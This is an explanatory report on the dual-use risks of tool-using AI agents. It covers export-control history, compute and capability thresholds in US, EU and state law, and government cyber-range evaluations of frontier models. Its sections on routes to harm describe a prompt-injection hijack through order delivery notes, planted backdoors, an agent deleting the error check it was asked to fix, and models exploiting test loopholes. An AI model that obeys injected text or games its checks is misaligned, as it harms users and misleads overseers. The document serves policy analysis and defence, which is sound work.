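# Dual-Use Risks of Tool-Using AI Agents and the Rules for Evaluating and Reporting Them

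## Tool-using agents and the meaning of dual use

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. With a chatbot, a person decides what to do with the text it produces, but an agent can run code, open web pages, change files or send emails itself. Companies use agents to repair software, search records and handle correspondence, and the same abilities are useful to anyone who wants to break into a network or steal personal data. Governments have therefore come to treat the strongest AI models as "dual-use", a term from arms export control that only partly fits AI.

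### How an agent works

A present-day agent is built around a foundation model. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, uses the term for large machine-learning models trained on vast datasets that developers can adapt to many different tasks. On its own, such a model takes an input, returns an output and retains nothing between exchanges. An agent therefore also needs a scaffold, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A tool is any software the agent can call, such as a browser, a command line, an email account or a database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent in much the same way in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions".

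Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why orders are failing and fix the fault. The scaffold passes this goal and a list of the available tools to the model. The model writes a plan to read the error log, find the faulty code, correct it and run the tests. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the input for it, in this case the command that opens the log. The model cannot open the log itself, so the scaffold runs the command and adds the result, say a page of errors that all point to the payment code, to the text that the model works from. The model then writes a tool call to open the payment code, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the run reaches the scaffold's limit on time or money.

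*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's run as a path: a sequence of steps, each with a type of action, an input and an output. The path is not fixed in advance, and two runs of the same agent on the same task may differ. It may therefore be hard to tell from a single step whether the run is safe. The paper's example is a financial analyst's agent that queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. Whether that email is routine or a leak depends on what the agent read earlier and who receives the message.

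An agent's bad action also takes effect immediately, whereas a bad answer does damage only once somebody relies on it. The person in charge may learn of the action only afterwards. NIST therefore limited its request to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and observed that operators can deploy agents with little or no human oversight.

An agent's risk depends on its scaffold as much as on its model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, treats an agent's behaviour as a function of both the model's parameters and the scaffold. The same model poses very different risks with read-only access to one database than with a command line and the shop's passwords. A list of tools is an imperfect guide to these risks. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that one connector to a code-hosting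 service can let an agent both read and change code, while several different search tools all do roughly the same thing. They propose that organisations assess agents by the actions they can take, such as running code or making payments.

A developer therefore cannot test a model as a chatbot and assume that the results carry over to agents. Some evidence suggests that they do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are in a chat window. Khoo and colleagues also conclude from recent research that agents are more prone to unsafe behaviour than their underlying models. Both sources summarise other people's experiments, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

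### Dual use, from goods to models

In export control, "dual-use" has a fairly settled meaning. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines a dual-use item in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* as one with both civil uses and uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The main international agreement on such items is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 countries founded in 1996. Its members keep a munitions list, which includes tanks and combat vessels, and a dual-use list, which includes electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment (Privacy International, *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*). Members agree on the lists by consensus, but each state applies them through its own laws and, in the words of the Wassenaar Arrangement, "on the basis of national discretion".

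The system also covers software. Its members added spyware in 2013, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that, as a general rule, states control software if a list describes it by technical parameters, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. They generally exempt software in the public domain. Catch-all controls cover unlisted items destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

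A rule of this kind suits spyware, which its makers build for spying, better than a general model, whose uses nobody fixes when building it. Hickey argues that foundation models are distinctive because they move so easily from one domain to another. A model that assists with medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one that answers customers could analyse intelligence. Other states then find it hard to tell civilian from military use at every stage, from the computing power used in training to the finished product. Brockmann reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that they would mostly fail the test of being "required" for a controlled item, and a rule broad enough to catch all transfers of general models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. He thinks the old approach can still work in some cases,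 because arms producers often collect and label their own training data, and a narrow model trained on such data is comparatively easy to classify.

Export law also fits AI models and agents poorly because it developed around discrete transfers, such as a crate or a set of blueprints. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, a foreign adversary need not obtain a model, because access to its public interface may be enough to draw out controlled technical information. An agent could even carry out an intrusion for a user abroad without that user receiving any controlled information.

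AI policy has partly adapted by using the word more loosely. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that US rules on pathogen research already applied "dual-use" to work that might endanger public health, crops or the environment, even if it had no military element. In AI, the term now usually describes technology that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, whoever the user is, but usage still varies. Executive Order 14110, the main US order on AI under President Biden, referred to "dual-use foundation models", while the EU AI Act covers some of the same dangers but, as CFG observes, does not apply the term to AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the newest US category, the "covered frontier model", to the sensors, lasers and avionics on the Wassenaar lists. The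 comparison fits the rule's purpose, which is early government oversight, but it fits the method less well, because officials place a model in the category by testing its cyber capabilities and need not consider what its makers designed it for.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two general models, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. By its account, the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and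 fix any flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and the government's letter gave no specifics. But if the account is right, defenders perform the disputed act every day, and the resulting list of flaws would be equally useful to an intruder. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls.

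### Three routes to harm

An agent can cause harm in three ways, which differ in who intends the harm. In misuse, the user intends it. In hijacking, an outsider intends it and gets the agent to work against its user. In the third case, nobody intends harm, but the agent does damage while pursuing the task it was given.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, drew similar lines in the January 2026 request for information. It asked about attacks through the data that a model meets in training or in use, and about models in which somebody has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Both are hijacking in a broad sense, because an outsider has interfered with the agent. It asked separately about uncompromised models that nonetheless threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. It left out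 misuse, and NIST told respondents that it was not seeking comments on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which it covers in separate draft guidelines. The division is sensible because securing an agent on behalf of its user is a different job from protecting other people against that user, as the shop's repair agent shows.

In a typical case of misuse, a user points the agent at a competitor's website and tells it to find a flaw and copy the customer records. The agent works as intended, so making it more reliable would only increase the harm. The remedies have to act on the user. The model can refuse, and the developer can check accounts, watch for suspicious patterns and close access. Criminal law provides a further remedy. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting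 people who use AI to break into computers, and expressly mentions those who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, though these companies also sell the tools.

In a hijacking, the shop owner is honest. An attacker places an order and writes an instruction in the delivery notes to send the customer database to an outside address. The agent reads the notes while looking for the fault, and may obey. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the underlying weakness "principal trust inversion", meaning that the agent treats whatever a tool returns as authoritative when it plans, although this is the least trustworthy input it has.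 Account checks don't help, because the account belongs to the victim. It can help to give the agent only the permissions its task needs (least privilege), or to train the model to rank its developer's and user's instructions above any text it comes across. NIST mentions both approaches.

An agent can also cause harm when there is no attacker. If the owner wants the errors to stop, the agent may delete the check that reports them. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that its author did not want. The agent may also simply make a mistake, as in an example from Khoo and colleagues where it overwhelms a database with repeated queries. Banning users or filtering out hostile text would not help in these cases, and the owner cannot withdraw permission to change the code without also giving up the repair. The useful measures are human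 approval before consequential actions, a copy of the system to practise on, and a way to undo changes. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluators' tests, which suggests that specification gaming is not confined to careless instructions.

These categories overlap somewhat. Someone who hijacks an agent is also misusing it, and tight permissions limit the damage from both mistakes and attacks. Khoo and colleagues add a case in which the flaw is in the tool, for instance because it doesn't check who sent a request before performing a privileged action.

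### The institutions and the US chronology

CAISI evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers and is the US government's main point of contact for the industry on testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name; its earlier documents use the name CAISI. The new name follows the wording of a presidential order of 29 September 2026, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

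US federal policy moved from one executive order to another in under three years:

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which defines the "dual-use foundation model".
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds it on his first day in office, as the Congressional Research Service records.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for a new action plan on AI.
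- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, according to NIST.
- July 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which gives CAISI seventeen tasks by NIST's count.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in the Federal Register, which aims at one national policy in place of differing state laws.
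- 8 January 2026: CAISI publishes its request for information on the security of agents.
- 17 February 2026: a page on standards for agents goes up as NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).
- 5 May 2026: NIST (2026) announces expanded agreements between CAISI and AI developers.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government testing of covered frontier models before release.

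## Which models count as dual-use

Lawmakers have tried several ways to decide which models a rule on dangerous models should cover: the amount of computation used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, the developer's revenue and, most recently, a threshold that the government keeps secret. The choice matters because a model can be subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models and still fall below every American computing threshold.

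### The 2023 definition

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lost its legal force in January 2025, but its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is still the natural starting point. Most later rules use only one or two elements of that definition.

Four of the definition's conditions describe the kind of model. It trains on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (it learns by predicting parts of its data, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), and can be applied in a wide range of contexts. Together, these conditions exclude narrow programs, such as one that only reads X-rays. The size condition was unusual. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out that the AI community also uses "foundation model" without any minimum size, and that not all foundation models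 show dual-use capabilities. The minimum also excludes a model with five billion parameters, however much it could help somebody build a weapon.

The remaining condition concerns danger. The model must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

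- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The list begins with "such as", so other dangers could count. But the examples set a high bar. The weapons example is about non-experts, so a model that saves an experienced chemist some time does not fit it. A model that can break into one badly built website does not fit the cyber example. Theft of personal data is not on the list, so it would count only if it were serious enough to threaten security in a broader sense.

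The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the category to models whose dangerous abilities do not show in the version on sale. The order does not define "easily". The word surely covers an afternoon of extra training that removes a model's refusals and surely excludes a second training run as expensive as the original, but many modifications fall between the two.

A model still counts as dual-use if its developer adds technical safeguards against misuse. This is sound because safeguards limit what users can get from a model without removing the underlying ability, which becomes available again once somebody steals the model or gets around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the government's dispute with the company in June 2026 was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

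A company cannot tell from this definition, before it trains a model, whether it will have to report anything. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied interim ones. Companies had to report any model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on whole or decimal numbers) to train. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This lower threshold also covered models that the definition seems to exclude, since a model trained mainly on gene sequences hardly has broad data or a wide range of uses. Computing clusters also had to be reported if their theoretical maximum speed reached 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

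### The rules that followed

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under Article 51, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if evaluations show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

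The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on more specific data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The definition has no minimum number of parameters and no condition about dangerous abilities. The bill addresses dangers under a separate term, "catastrophic risk", which describes what developers have to assess.

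Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer", with more extensive duties, if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Under the statute, smaller frontier developers also have basic duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes the statute more narrowly, treating revenue as a condition for being covered at all.

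New York and Illinois use the same two numbers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research. Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align the act with California's and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became the third such state law when Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the yearly independent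 audit the act's most significant departure from the other two. The audit requirement changes what large developers must do but not which models are covered.

The federal government has since stopped using computation as a criterion. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The test covers neither help with biological or chemical weapons nor evasion of human control. Developers can ask whether a model under development meets the designation, but participation in this process and in the 30-day government review is voluntary.

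The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The White House does not plan to publish the framework that supplies the definition. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on several people briefed at the White House, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the trained parameters) private, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model.

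| Rule | Category | Test for the model | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Dual-use foundation model | Broad model with seriously dangerous abilities; reporting above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Companies developing such models | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or Commission decision | Providers of such models | Applies since August 2025 |
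| California SB 53 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | All frontier developers; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, for models with a link to New York | Amended act takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois act | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
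| US Executive Order 14409 | Covered frontier model | Classified cyber benchmark; reportedly closed models only | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Signed June 2026; framework unpublished |

### A worked example

In an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes a hardware-based and an architecture-based way of estimating training computation. A hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their effective speed and the time they ran. An architecture estimate starts from the model, and for an ordinary language model it comes down to a short formula:

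training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the result is

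6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of the American one. EU law presumes that this model poses systemic risk. It is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, however much its developer earns. It is easily large enough for the definition in Executive Order 14110 and would have met it if its abilities were dangerous enough, but the order's interim reporting duty would not have applied. These figures are not enough to determine whether it would be a covered frontier model today.

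With the same number of parameters, the developer would cross the EU's threshold at about 4.2 trillion tokens and the states' threshold at about 42 trillion. It could also cross the states' threshold later by adding another 6.4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. An error of 20 or 30 percent would not change which thresholds a model this far from both of them crosses.

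The tenfold gap between the thresholds considerably changes how many models each law covers. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that California's law would in practice cover only those three models and their developers, xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because it relies on outside estimates, and Anthropic and Google may be missing from the top group only because outsiders lacked the information to place their models there.

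### Hard cases

An excellent scaffold can let a moderate-sized model, trained with well below 10^25 operations, search for flaws, test its ideas and try again hundreds of times. The scaffold adds nothing to the training total, so it cannot push the model over any of the computing thresholds. Under Executive Order 14110, the question would have been whether wrapping a model in software counts as modifying it. The order defined a model as one component of an information system, which suggests that wrapping does not count. A capability test can catch the combination of model and scaffold only if the testers' scaffold is about as good as an attacker's, and the contents of the current federal test are secret.

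Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act tacitly makes two assumptions that don't hold up well for agents: that systems and models have clear boundaries when they go into use, and that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They doubt that rules built around discrete models or systems can deal with risks that arise once agents are deployed. The criticism applies at least as strongly to the state laws, which define a frontier model by its training. For agents, this is probably the most serious gap in the existing definitions.

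Suppose a company publishes the weights of the model in the worked example, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and a stranger fine-tunes it to write attack code. Whether the stranger takes on a provider's duties depends on how big the change is. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the Commission's indicative test, which is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations in this case. If the stranger cannot know or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25. Fine-tuning that removes refusals normally takes a tiny fraction of either amount.

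The stranger who fine-tunes the model would probably also fall outside the American state laws, even if training the original took more than 10^26 operations. Those laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and a little extra training on someone else's model takes far less. The 2023 phrase "could be easily modified" covered this situation more directly, because it classified the original model partly by what others could easily turn it into. Who is responsible for harm after the fine-tuning is a separate question.

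A model used only inside the company that developed it can still do damage, particularly as an agent with access to the company's code and computers. SB 53 covers such a model because the law defines frontier models by their training. But it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a transparency report. Instead, large frontier developers, meaning those above the revenue line, must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Smaller developers do not have to send these summaries.

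EU law seems weaker on this point. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that used a model solely to speed up its own research could therefore argue that its duties had not begun. Executive Order 14110 was stricter because it required companies to report training that was under way or planned. The current federal framework allows developers to share unfinished models, but Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible.

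The last case is a model that matches last year's best but took less compute to train. If better methods cut the training total to 5 × 10^24 operations, the model is below the EU's threshold and far below the states'. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The European Commission could designate such a model without a new law.

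If the reports are right, the federal framework handles this case badly. Last year's best model may have been dangerous enough to be covered, and a model that matches it today has the same abilities but is no longer state of the art. Defenders could have spent the year repairing the flaws that the earlier model could find. That is a fair point about cyberattacks, provided that defenders used the time well and cheaper models really hack as well as their scores suggest, but it is much less persuasive about biological weapons.

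### The arguments for each kind of threshold

The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for ones that are simple, give an early answer and let outsiders check that answer. A computing threshold is simple and gives an early answer, and outsiders can check it tolerably well.

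The main objection to a computation threshold is that computation is a proxy for danger, and the relation between them changes. According to CSIS, models just above 10^26 operations may turn out to cause no serious incidents, while more efficient training may give smaller models frontier abilities. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, objecting that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure but requires much less of developers.

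In Europe the debate is mostly about where to set the computing threshold. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to MLex, a regulatory news service, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supports revising it and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold on its own authority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, and work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission postponed. By April, Bertuzzi (2026) was reporting that tens of models would pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. A higher threshold would relieve developers who are no longer near the frontier, but it would not address capable models that are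 cheap to train, for which the postponed criteria matter more.

Some American legislators have tried to cover cheaper models by adding other criteria. An earlier version of New York's act covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if the computing cost was at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 prompted this clause, and points out that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that it would not cover. New York dropped the clause. A Michigan bill would instead cover developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on models in the previous twelve months. Cost is hard to measure, however. DeepSeek-R1 purportedly cost $6 million, but the computing behind it, including earlier experiments, seems to have cost far more.

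A capability threshold avoids these difficulties because it measures what lawmakers worry about, so it can cover a small, dangerous model and exclude a large, harmless one. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a company about to begin an expensive training run cannot be sure which duties will follow. A low score may also mean only that the testers used poor tools or gave up too early. The EU combines a presumption based on computing power, which can apply early, with a power to designate models by capability later. This looks like the most defensible design so far, though its value depends on whether the Commission uses its power to designate.

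Revenue thresholds exist to protect small companies. California's findings cite "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is also easy to check in a company's accounts. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the threshold by putting its laboratory into a small subsidiary. The objection is that revenue does not measure danger, or even resources. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could train a model beyond 10^26 operations and have only the basic duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

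Executive Order 14409 does not explain why its benchmark is classified. One plausible reason is that a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them. Another is that the tasks might reveal which weaknesses the government considers most serious. But classification also prevents companies from working out for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders from checking that officials treat similar models alike. Axios reports that companies not invited to the White House meetings still did not know what the framework contained. These problems would be worse if penalties depended on the category, but participation is voluntary. Even so, the government could have published the definition while keeping the test tasks secret.

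### Open models and the 2026 framework

The federal government was already cautious about restricting open models before 2026. Executive Order 14110 stated that publishing a model's weights can substantially benefit innovation but also lets other people remove the safeguards, and it called for a study. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence about the added risks of open weights to justify restrictions, but recommended that the government gather more evidence and keep the option of restricting them later. The 2026 framework goes further. It reportedly excludes open models from the testing scheme and states that nothing in the framework restricts them once they are public.

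Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes people on both sides. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said that voluntary cooperation before release was never the right way to deal with Kimi K3 or Qwen, open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. He sees limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate dispute over access and government purchasing. The Commerce Department, for instance, has considered using its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution replied that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration probably does not want.

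Hoefer is right that Chinese laboratories would be unlikely to volunteer, but his argument does not justify leaving out an American company about to publish its weights. Such a company could cooperate as easily as a closed developer, and testing before release would matter more for it because nobody can recall published weights.

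## Cybersecurity and agents that can both attack and defend

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of dual use because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let somebody make software do what its owner never intended. Security engineers and intruders both read the code or probe the running program, guess where it might fail, and test the guess. Their work differs only after they confirm a flaw, when the engineer writes a patch and the intruder writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Engineers often write exploits too, to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

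*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls many cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and asks companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage the risks. In a small example from UK AISI's own defences, staff used several frontier models over two weeks to search a staging copy of its research platform for misconfigurations. They found and fixed several, including one that allowed an attacker to impersonate other users. An intruder with the same models and access could have found it too.

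### What tools add

A model without tools can only suggest where a flaw might be. With a command line, an agent can run the program, test the suggestion, read the error and try something else. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that developers can make an agent more capable by adding tools, without adapting the model, because each tool comes with its own documentation.

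*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports results from XBOW, a company that uses AI to test software for flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was better at attacking web applications without their source code than the older GPT-5 was with it. GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities, while GPT-5 missed 40%. XBOW attributes the gain to the newer model's ability to reach a flaw and prove it on the running system.

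An agent's chance of success also depends on how long it can keep trying. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks. Performance rose log-linearly with the computation spent on an attempt, so each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. An agent can also start over. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Attempts on a real company would not be independent, since a failed intrusion may alert its staff. But an agent looking for flaws in its own copy of a program can fail repeatedly without alerting the target, for as long as its owner pays for the computation.

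### From weak networks to hardened ones

The best public evidence on attacks comes from government testers, who have no product to sell and report their failures along with their successes. UK AISI uses narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four subnets, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

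| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2, open weights (June 2026) | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3, open weights (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

These scores are weak evidence of how well a model could attack a well-defended company. The range was designed with a route for the attacker, who starts with network access. Nobody watches for intruders, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if directed to and given initial access. But many real organisations probably fit that description.

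The same assessment used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model is given a known vulnerability and must turn it into a working exploit, with partial credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models averaged 20 of the 41 cases. Chrome's engine is real, carefully maintained software, so it is harder to exploit than a program with a planted flaw. But installing the patch for a known vulnerability protects users from exploits for it, so the result mainly applies to the days or months before people update.

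UK AISI and the security company SpecterOps then built Zero Energy, a range with better defences. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows systems for corporate use, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. It contains no planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, presents the test results. The models started with a network connection but no account on the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

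Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the test range and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the UK institute that runs the test had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he had expected the range to last much longer.

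Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company in several respects. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats:

- The testers had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No security team, human or AI, responded to alerts.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it worked badly with the simulation.
- The systems lacked any patches from September 2026 onwards.
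- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The router mistake makes the result weak evidence about breaking in from the internet, but it matters less for what the models did once inside. The missing security team is the more serious gap, because a median run of 15 hours would give an alert team plenty of time to notice something. Zero Energy therefore shows that careful configuration alone does not stop the best models, but not whether adding human monitoring would stop them. The results may also understate what agents can do, since the institute notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human expert steering the agent could improve them.

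OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. It can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy resembles the second criterion, and Constantin reports that UK AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the threshold.

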